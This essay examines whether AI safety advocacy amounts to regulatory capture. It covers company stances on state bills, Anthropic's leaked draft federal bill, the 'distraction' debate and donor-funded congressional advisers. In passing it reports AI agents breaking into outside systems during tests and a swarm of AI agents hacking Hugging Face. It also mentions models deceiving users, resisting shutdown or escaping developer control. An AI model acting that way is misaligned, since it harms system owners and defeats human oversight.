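The best-known version of the charge came from the White House. On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who then led its policy work, published an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, in which he described advanced AI as a "mysterious creature" that people should not mistake for a predictable machine. The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

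Clark called the attack perplexing and replied that working with start-ups had shaped Anthropic's views on regulation and on the need for a federal standard. A week later Dario Amodei wrote in a longer answer that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He added that SB 53, the California law the company had supported, exempted firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

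The point about customers answers only part of the charge. Anthropic earns money from a start-up that builds a legal research tool on its model, Claude, but loses business to one that trains a competing model, so it could want many of the first kind and none of the second. The exemption is a better reply because it covers both kinds of start-up.

Sacks's claim about responsibility does not fit the chronology. California legislators introduced SB 1047, the first big state bill on frontier models, in February 2024. Anthropic did not ask for the bill, and it wanted amendments that would have weakened it. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the company's request to "focus the bill on holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" instead of deciding in advance which precautions they must take. Participants found the request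 alarming. It is also close to the opposite of what the capture theory predicts, since a company that wanted to keep rivals out would ask the state to require more permissions before release.

### Which companies opposed which bills

OpenAI gave the theory its best early evidence. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. Yet when California considered a real bill the following year, OpenAI opposed it. The companies' positions on four state bills look like this:

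| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Sought changes, then said benefits probably exceeded costs | Opposed | Google and Meta opposed; Elon Musk, owner of xAI, supported |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Endorsed | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Technology trade groups opposed |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Criticised the draft, later supportive | Supportive by the time of signing | Andreessen Horowitz opposed |
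| Massachusetts bill, 2026 | Backed | Objected, preferring an approach from Illinois | Encode and the Secure AI Project backed it |

The largest AI companies mostly fought safety rules or asked for weaker ones, as most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 had feared. If the rules protected these companies, the companies should have wanted them. Anthropic is a partial exception. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* describes it as the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that it sided with two safety groups against OpenAI's objections. But its support for safety rules was not consistent. In June 2025 Anthropic's Clark complained that the RAISE Act's definitions were too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. Sacks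 made much the same complaint about Anthropic four months later.

SB 53 could also have helped Anthropic in a subtler way. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that the law would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Such a rule adds little burden for a company that already complies and more for a less careful rival. But that rival would be another very large company, and Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar practices, so the advantage was probably small. Supporters of the law would add that safety regulation is meant to make careless companies behave like careful ones.

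Size thresholds answer most of the start-up objection. With a threshold of $500 million, the hypothetical start-up in the first table pays nothing. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress used the same figure to define the large developers it would cover, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Revenue thresholds can even favour newcomers enough that safety advocates should worry, because a laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it sells anything.

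Two parts of the objection still hold. A company just above the threshold takes on the whole cost of compliance at once, and it is the challenger most likely to threaten the leaders. A start-up that is exempt as a developer may also depend on a free model from a company that is not exempt. If Meta, for example, stopped publishing its models because of the rules, the start-up would have to buy from a company such as Anthropic, which would benefit.

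### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that the evidence of AI's risks had become "undeniable" and that earlier policies were not enough. An accompanying framework proposed mandatory testing of frontier models and a government power to block dangerous ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying "to lock in its own dominance". The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* called the timing deliberate. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it was in court with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it as a supply chain risk. That summer the administration imposed export controls that shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models.

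On 16 October, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) sets out its terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each lab and its models. The lab could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and they would have to report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

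Commerce could not then stop the model on its own. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and the draft barred every other federal agency from suspending a model. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who was "viscerally angry" about the draft, noticed that it did not require the judge to consider the harm of not stopping the model.

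These restrictions on blocking would help Anthropic most. The company had just lost two models after what Politico described as a "whirlwind series of phone calls" with officials, so it had an obvious interest in getting a hearing before a judge. The evaluator clauses would also help, because evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal institute that has also had Open Philanthropy grants, expected them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Preemption would replace state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting with one federal set, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk. Because Commerce would have no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, only another act of Congress could tighten the rules.

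Other clauses would require the company to write a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents to the Commerce Department and let outsiders examine its work. Anthropic already did several of these things voluntarily and could stop, but the draft would make them legal duties. Hashim also thought the draft handled company security and the automation of AI research better than the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill.

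Little in Anthropic's draft resembles the kind of barrier Stigler described, a licence that rivals cannot afford. Cheap evaluators who certify themselves would lower the fixed cost of compliance, and the protection from sudden shutdowns would benefit OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic. The draft is closer to corrosive capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened or removed. It does more to protect the whole frontier industry from the state than to use the state against Anthropic's competitors, which is what critics on the right had warned Anthropic would do.

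Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft bill in a post quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that the draft turned the June framework into legislative language at the request of policymakers and left out some of what the company wanted. He said the harm thresholds came straight from California law. He called the power to halt a model "substantial" and said it needed protection against abuse, so a court should apply a real standard, as courts do in emergencies over workplace safety or chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace safety law a judge can order a halt without first notifying the company, and that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He concluded that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards.

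Both are reasonable positions on a hard question, and one can think Anthropic drew the line in the wrong place without suspecting its motives. Cimino said the bill would leave the government's other national security powers and export controls intact, but that is hard to reconcile with language quoted by Politico, which prohibits any other "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Cimino admitted the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and said it would change.

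The draft clearly passes the action test, since a company spokesperson confirmed it. There is a fair case that it also passes the departure test, because it would have displaced parts of the frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois and, in Calvin's reading, made a dangerous model harder to stop than before. It has not passed the movement test. Politico did not report that any member planned to introduce it, and Anthropic was promising to rewrite it within days of the leak. By 1 December Amodei was again asking Congress for rules, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside the company. The draft was an attempt to shape a law in the company's favour, and it has so far had little success. The Baptists did not go along with it. Encode, which had supported the same Massachusetts bill as Anthropic, attacked the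 draft as soon as it could read the clauses.

### Financial strain and the call to slow down

The left-wing American Prospect offered a different commercial explanation in September 2026. Amodei had just published an essay urging the industry to slow down and suggesting that the biggest companies coordinate, and Altman had put off OpenAI's stock market flotation, citing "everything happening with safety". In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that the real reason for both might be how fast OpenAI and Anthropic were spending money. They described a standards body that the two companies were reportedly setting up with Google as "cartelization", and took Amodei's remark that the public needs "a stake" in AI as a request for taxpayers' money. West (2026) had already asked Congress to stop a bailout of the industry, in testimony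 to the Senate Banking Committee in June.

The charge is economically plausible. Each lab spends heavily on its next model largely because the others do. A lab that stopped alone would lose customers to the rest, but if all stopped together, each could keep selling its existing models and save the cost of training new ones. Antitrust law exists to prevent such agreements between competitors. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that it might prohibit even the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. The companies may therefore need a legal exemption from the government, which would itself be valuable to the market leaders.

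A lab that believed its next model might be dangerous, and that its rivals would build theirs anyway, would also want everyone to stop at once. Heavy spending gives the companies a financial motive for a pause, but doesn't show that this is their reason for wanting one. Altman's delay doesn't settle the question either, because a company short of cash would normally want to sell shares, unless it expected investors to offer a bad price. The terms of an actual pause would be better evidence. A cartel that only wanted to save money would have little use for outside inspectors with access to the labs' computing records. A pause that the leaders policed themselves, and that also stopped smaller companies from catching up, would look much more like the arrangement Wimbish and Dayen describe.

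## The charge that extinction risk displaced present harms

Talk of catastrophe could also benefit the leading AI companies even if it never brought them a licence, a lenient auditor or a cartel. If ministers and legislators spend their limited time on extinction, they have less for the harms that AI already does, and the companies avoid the rules that would have cost them money soonest. AI ethics researchers and civil society groups have made this argument since 2023, citing biased hiring and lending software, police surveillance, the treatment of workers and the market power of a few firms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, said in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

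### The argument from scarce attention

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners wrote to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quotes the letter at length. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main trade union federations of Britain and the United States. They called the summit "a closed door event, overly focused on speculation" about remote risks from systems whose makers "now seek to shape the rules". The risks they listed included workers being sacked by software, lenders profiling applicants by postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited methods of predicting crime.

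The letter makes two complaints, one about the guest list and one about the agenda. The signatories are reliable on the guest list, since they knew whether they had been invited. But the unions' exclusion doesn't show that the focus on extinction was the reason, because a government that preferred technology executives might have left them out of a summit on bias too. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group, one of the letter's three organisers, put the commercial complaint most directly, saying the government was letting businesses that "create and profit from AI systems" set Britain's agenda.

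AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions, has published one of the fullest versions of the argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object first to the arithmetic of longtermism. If a trillion people might live in the future, an action that cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point would count as saving ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive, and would outweigh any injustice to a living job applicant. Work on present and distant harms could in principle help each other, they write, but this way of counting is "designed to override the other".

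Their second objection is that a focus on extinction risk does little to threaten AI companies' profits. If AI stays under control, the companies go on making money, and if it doesn't, money no longer matters. A company can therefore fund research on superintelligence and look responsible at little cost to its present business, whereas a rule against emotionally manipulative chatbots might lose it customers this year.

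Critics can fairly attack the arithmetic, but the case for worrying about AI catastrophe doesn't depend on it. A senator can fear an AI-assisted pandemic within five years without considering future generations. AlgorithmWatch itself says it takes long-term risks seriously and objects to making them the sole focus. The point about profit holds when the fear leads to speeches and research grants, but not when it leads to compulsory tests or liability, which is why OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. So the argument fits the autumn of 2023, when governments were discussing extinction but had passed no law about it, better than the years since.

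The complaint is also about money. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, far more than most campaigners against biased software ever receive. The imbalance is real, but displacement would mean that donors had taken money away from work on present harms. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for that work.

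The charge is true only if at least one of three separate changes occurred after 2023: the public came to care less about present harms, officials spent less time on them, or laws against them stalled.

### What the public worried about

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, tested the claim about the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 Britons. Each participant read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would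 be.

Readers who saw the extinction headlines became more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the displacement argument is right, they should also have become less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The table shows how their ratings of these harms differed from the control group's. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually require a probability below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant.

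| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Can AI cause them? | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Can AI cause them? | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How large an impact? | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
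| How large an impact? | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results suggests any distraction from present harms. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question a month later with a larger sample. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, present harms than existential ones.

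The experiment is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, but it has limits. Participants saw a handful of headlines once, while the critics complain about years of coverage. By February 2024, even the control group had lived through months of stories about extinction. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas ministers have limited time and must choose which dangers to work on.

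Some safety advocates have claimed more than the study shows. The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites it as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, rightly notes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

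### What officials spent their time on

The best test of this charge would be a count of the meetings, hearings and staff hours devoted to each kind of risk before and after the spring of 2023, but no such count seems to exist. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* is unusual in reporting surveys from both 2022 and 2023, but these recorded officials' opinions, not how they spent their time. Also, no one had accused local officials of being distracted.

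Published agendas are the next best evidence of displacement, and they conflict. At Bletchley, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers or related subjects, and the other included democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and domestic processes were better suited to addressing bias and job losses. Yet President Biden's executive order, signed the same week, covered discrimination, privacy and displaced workers alongside frontier models.

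The priorities of American state legislators are easier to trace, because every bill has a subject. A chart in *AI Legislation Trends Across the States* (2025), from the National Conference of State Legislatures, sorts the AI bills of 2025 under 17 headings. There were 475 on private companies' use of AI, 251 on government, 152 on health, 119 on labour and employment, 69 on housing and 56 on elections. Catastrophic risk has no separate heading. Some frontier bills must fall under "private sector use" or "responsible use", and one bill can probably appear under several headings. Even so, these numbers suggest that state legislators were still paying attention to present harms.

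The critics' best evidence is recent and comes from Washington. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the debate over whether to slow frontier AI dominated American technology policy that month. That is what a shift in officials' attention would look like, but one month of news is a poor guide to three years of official work. A present harm also partly drove the debate, as AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. Congress did not turn the attention into law, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

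AlgorithmWatch says Max Katz's fellowship in Senator Heinrich's office demonstrates direct influence on policymakers, but the fellowship shows only access. A critic would also have to name something that Heinrich's office put aside to establish displacement.

### What the states enacted

Researchers at New York University count the technology laws that states pass each year. They counted 107 AI laws in 2024, according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers passed 200+ tech laws in ’24, report finds* (2024), and 159 in 2025, according to *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025). By 1 July 2026 they had counted 109 for the year, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). The number of laws rose on some subjects and fell on others.

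| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI laws | 107 | 159 | 109 |
| Companion chatbots | No figure | 2 | 14 |
| Broad protection from algorithmic discrimination | 1 (Colorado) | 0 | Colorado cut back its law |
| Safety of frontier models | 0 | 2 | Illinois bill passed, not yet in force |

MultiState, a government-relations firm that tracks bills for clients, gives a finer breakdown for 2025. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 laws, slightly fewer than the university does. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people), 22 covered only the government's own use of AI, and 27 imposed no duties on anyone. The remaining 28 imposed duties on private companies, and only two of them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were frontier safety laws.

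Most of the other laws concerned harms that people already faced. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) lists a Maryland law that stops health insurers from letting software alone deny treatment, an Illinois law that keeps chatbots from acting as therapists, and a New York law against software that helps landlords coordinate rents. In 2026 at least six more states, including Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington, restricted health insurers' use of AI. At the end of the year, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group that dislikes much of this legislation, still saw both kinds of law advancing. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) mentions new California laws on chatbots and digital replicas alongside the Illinois requirement for audits of frontier developers.

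*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, concludes from similar evidence that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". That is roughly right, but rising totals are not enough to prove it. Legislators became more interested in all AI issues after ChatGPT's release, and the number of laws on present harms might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

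A stronger reply from the critics is that the states passed the easy laws. A deepfake law mostly punishes the person who makes the fake. The laws that ethics researchers wanted most would make employers, lenders and landlords check their software for discrimination. Legislators introduced dozens of such comprehensive bills in 2025, and none became law. Virginia's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it. Colorado, the only state with such a law, first delayed it and then reduced its scope.

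The order of events suggests that extinction risk did not cause this retreat. Colorado passed its discrimination law in 2024, a year after the extinction statement, when any displacement should already have begun. Discrimination bills also got furthest in different states (Colorado and Virginia) from those that passed the frontier laws (California, New York and Illinois). Babwah Brennen and colleagues attribute the retreat partly to the Trump administration's hostility to diversity programmes, and MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* points to industry pushback against AI bills in general. Both explain the retreat more directly than a shortage of attention does, since a legislator who gave up on a discrimination bill because employers lobbied against it was still paying attention to the subject.

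### Bills and letters that served both camps

The two camps have sometimes wanted the same thing. Both had reason to fight the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which threatened rules on both discrimination and frontier models. Encode has worked on both kinds of issue, starting with bail algorithms and now lobbying on frontier models.

In Britain, PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, organised a letter in August 2025 accusing Google DeepMind of breaking international safety pledges. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety tests. According to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, the parliamentarians who signed included Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for digital rights. Kidron founded 5Rights, a children's rights group that had signed the 2023 letter against the summit's focus on existential risk. The two camps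 share an interest here, because researchers who study bias and researchers who study bioweapons both need the company to publish its tests.

Chatbot laws may bring the camps closer. A California bill of 2026 proposed that companies assess the risks of companion chatbots before release, with a focus on children and self-harm. Safety advocates ask much the same of frontier developers. They also have a tactical reason to support such bills. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more in response to messages about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want rules for frontier models would do better to begin with the harm chatbots may do to teenagers than with extinction.

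## The defence that this is ordinary and open advocacy

Campaigners who lead with chatbots and teenagers because voters care about them are doing what campaigners for most causes do. AI safety advocates likewise defend everything their critics call capture as ordinary advocacy. They argue that legislators know little about AI and need someone to explain it, and that people with no product to sell can do so more honestly than the companies, which already have far more lobbyists. They add that democratic advocacy consists of making a case to officials who remain free to reject it.

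### What legislators know about AI

Between September 2024 and February 2026 Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI gave 140 introductory briefings to British parliamentarians and their staff. García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that many were surprised to learn that no engineer programs a model to deceive its users or resist being shut down. According to an earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, and most of these had used a chatbot occasionally, for example to help write a speech. The percentage is only a rough guide because it rests on a campaigner's impressions of people who agreed to be briefed.

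Members of Congress describe themselves in similar terms. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, says in Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) that Congress is "flying blind". Congressional aides matter even more, because they sometimes write the bills. After a Washington conference in November, ethanelasky (2026) reported in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* that many aides want to know more about AI and do not know whom to trust.

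If safety advocates stayed away, other interested parties would take their place. Technology companies were already helping to pay for some congressional AI fellows in 2023, and they also supply draft bills, as Anthropic did in 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) calls fellowships for technologists "a good start" and recommends "healthy skepticism" towards the companies' drafts. The Federation is not neutral either, since it offers legislators its own policy proposals and has received a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

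The shortage of expertise justifies outside advice, but not letting one donor pay for so much of it. An official who cannot judge a technical claim also cannot easily tell whether the adviser making it is biased. Congress therefore needs more help when it knows less, and should also choose its advisers more carefully.

### The office that Congress closed

Congress used to employ its own advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. In the 1960s, the committees that oversaw federal research had relied on expert witnesses from the agencies that would spend the research money. Representative Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, complained that Congress was "outmanned and outgunned", and he and Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, spent years building support for an alternative. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office.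 Experts and interested parties who disagreed sat on the same panels, and the office's reports set out options without recommending one.

The office needed most of a decade to earn both parties' trust, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). By 1977 its first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a New York Times columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Board members also had their own aides working there. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the office out of party fights. In 1984 the Pentagon asked it to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and it refused.

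Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) blames Newt Gingrich, then the Republican speaker of the House, and a conservative movement that preferred to defer to industry. Moran writes for the Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning watchdog. The Federation of American Scientists says too few members ever used the office. Both explanations may be right, because low use would have left the office with few defenders in Congress.

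On 29 October 2026 Takano, three other Democrats and the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment as the Congressional Office of Technology. According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the new office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks and avoid duplicating the work of Congress's existing research and audit agencies, which took on some of the old office's role. Its staff might include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups for up to a year. The bill names no budget, though supporters most recently asked for $6 million. Similar bills have failed, and this one had about two months to pass.

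Six million dollars is less than the roughly $10 million a year that donors gave the Horizon Institute between 2022 and 2024. With that money Congress could reduce its dependence on Open Philanthropy's successor, technology companies and any future donor. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, made the case for permanent staff in 2023, telling The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships "are not a long-term solution by themselves". However, the staffing plan could bring back part of the problem, because an engineer on a year's leave from Google, or from a think tank that Coefficient Giving funds, has an employer to go back to.

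### Advocates without a product

The clearest difference between the advocates and an industry lobby is financial. Stigler's oil refiners made money from the import quotas they wanted, but a researcher who fears extinction and asks for compulsory testing of AI models does not profit from that testing.

The lack of a profit motive does not rebut the charge of cultural capture, which is about why an official believes something. A senator might accept a claim because the person making it has an impressive degree and shares several friends with the staff. Those would be poor reasons even if the adviser were honest and unpaid. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the primary role of groups like Horizon is "more cultural", by which he meant helping engineers and officials understand each other. Such help is useful, but it also builds the shared outlook and social ties that Kwak describes.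 Campos and Schiff cite a complaint that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". If that is right, a senator who consulted three advocates might hear the same assumptions three times. All this makes cultural capture possible, but to prove it, a critic would still have to show that it harmed the public.

Advocates can also have interests without making a profit. Laws that require independent checks on AI models create work for evaluators, and several leading evaluators are safety nonprofits. People involved in writing one federal bill told ethanelasky, who works in AI safety, about possible conditions for licensing evaluators. One would admit only for-profit evaluators. Another would exclude any funded by donors with ties to the labs, which might rule out every Coefficient grantee because Dustin Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. ethanelasky thought the case for favouring commercial evaluators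 "ludicrous". The account is second-hand and names no one because of the conference's rules, but it suggests that some people drafting AI laws already treat philanthropic money as a conflict of interest.

That conflict may grow. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate that Anthropic and OpenAI's planned stock market flotations would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Smith expects Coefficient, a favourite of Anthropic's executives, to be one of the two main channels for the money. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But if its future donors hold mostly Anthropic shares, a law that hurt the company would also shrink the budget for AI safety grants, even if nobody at the foundation owned shares.

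### Private money and public decisions

In *Just Giving* (2018), the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich argues that a big foundation exercises power, whether or not its donors profit, and that a democracy should scrutinise this power instead of simply being grateful for the gift. A company that serves people badly loses customers, and a politician who does so can lose an election. A foundation has neither customers nor voters, so a voter who thinks Moskovitz and Tuna are wrong about AI has no way to remove them. The people who know a foundation's work best often depend on its grants. American donors also get a tax deduction, so other taxpayers cover part of the cost of policies they may dislike.

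Reich thinks foundations can serve democracy by paying for long, risky experiments that companies and elected governments would avoid, as long as the public then decides what to do with the results. Berger defends Coefficient on similar grounds. He told Smith that philanthropy suits "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument but no voting majority or market behind them. AI safety seemed weird when the foundation took it up a decade ago. In July 2026, after a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI called in Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Coefficient had helped Redwood get started and had given it $36 million the previous November. Berger says this kind of organisation "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

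Redwood is a good example of what Reich wants foundations to do. Berger's argument works less well for legislation, because a law also binds people who would have voted against it. A donor who helps to pass a rule that most voters oppose is using the unaccountable power that worries Reich. If most voters support the rule, it is not a non-majoritarian cause and needs a different defence. The best one is that elected legislators cast the deciding votes, and it is stronger if they also heard from advisers whom the donor did not pay.

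Donors have paid for specialists inside government before, sometimes with little lasting objection. In 1909 John D. Rockefeller gave $1 million to fight hookworm, an intestinal parasite, in the American South. His commission worked through state health boards and paid the doctors who directed each state's campaign. Hardly anyone now calls this capture, but a doctor could show a sceptic the parasite's eggs under a microscope, the medicine was cheap, and no industry lost money from the treatment.

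AI safety advocates cannot offer proof of that kind. Campos and Schiff point out that environmental campaigners can measure water quality or carbon emissions, whereas no one can tell from a year without an AI catastrophe who, if anyone, prevented one. Climate policy falls in between, because the science is strong but the remedies cost particular industries a great deal. In 2017 Michael Bloomberg's foundation funded a centre at New York University that paid for lawyers to work on environmental cases inside state attorneys general's offices. Conservative and industry groups attacked the centre in much the same terms critics later used against Open Philanthropy.

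People seem to mind donor-paid officials less when they already agree about the problem those officials work on. This is partly bias but also partly reasonable, because wide agreement is some evidence that the donor isn't imposing a private opinion. Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers in 2023, before such agreement existed about AI. Its defenders can reply that waiting for everyone to agree would have defeated the purpose of preparing early.

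### A larger opponent

García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists who worked for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, and Moran says six of the largest technology companies together now employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. Many of these lobbyists work on tax, antitrust or government contracts, so the totals overstate how many oppose AI safety rules. The totals still make it hard to believe that legislators heard only from the safety side.

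The imbalance is weaker evidence on whether the advocates' own methods were fair. Two lobbies can both have too much influence, and the industry was not always united against the safety advocates, since Anthropic sometimes sided with them. Head counts also don't measure access. A fellow works in a senator's office all year, while a company lobbyist may get half an hour with an aide there.

### From private advice to public campaigns

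The claim that advocates simply persuade people with arguments holds only if they say what they believe. Some of the sharpest doubts about whether they do came from inside the movement. In an October 2023 essay, Leahy and Gabe described a hypothetical safety advocate who privately wants AI development to stop but thinks officials would find this extreme. The advocate asks for something milder and keeps quiet about the rest, without telling an outright lie. Leahy and Gabe still call this lying, because it predictably leaves people with false beliefs. They also think it fails as a strategy, since officials will never consider a halt if the people who want one don't ask for it.

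Most lobbyists ask for what they think they can get, and officials know it. The practice is harder to excuse in an adviser whom an office has taken on as a neutral expert, because officials there have less reason to expect a hidden position. If Leahy and Gabe are right, an official who agreed to a modest reporting rule may have heard only the mildest of the adviser's views.

Other critics thought the movement was too close to the companies. Campos and Schiff trace the ties to the start of the industry, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became their first investor. Lightcone Infrastructure, a central organisation in the movement, later shut one of its core programmes because it seriously doubted whether the programme had done more good than harm, given the chances it had to speed up AI progress. Campaigners for a pause complained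 that funders avoided public campaigning because they might lose their influence inside the labs.

Money also went mainly to research. García Martínez cites an estimate from May 2025 that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. The Center for AI Policy, which openly lobbied Congress for strict rules, closed that year. Its people blamed their own hiring mistakes, but also funders, who they said preferred research and held advocacy to too high a standard.

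Campos and Schiff write that a growing part of the movement turned to public activism after the open letters of 2023. ControlAI, which went further than most, started briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. It asked them to sign a public statement that mentioned extinction and called for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Members and aides warned that nobody would sign a statement that used the word, but more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. In *ControlAI’s 2025 Impact Report*, the group promises to inform lawmakers "without mincing words". Connor Leahy, the essay's co-author, now directs its American work. ControlAI says it has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages asking elected officials to prohibit superintelligence.

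A campaign like this is much easier to defend than a donor-funded adviser, because anyone can read the statement, see who signed it and argue back. But its openness doesn't mean that the arguments alone persuaded members to sign. García Martínez says the first few signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and members found it easier to sign once people they trusted had done so. The bank regulators Kwak describes were also influenced by people in their own circle.

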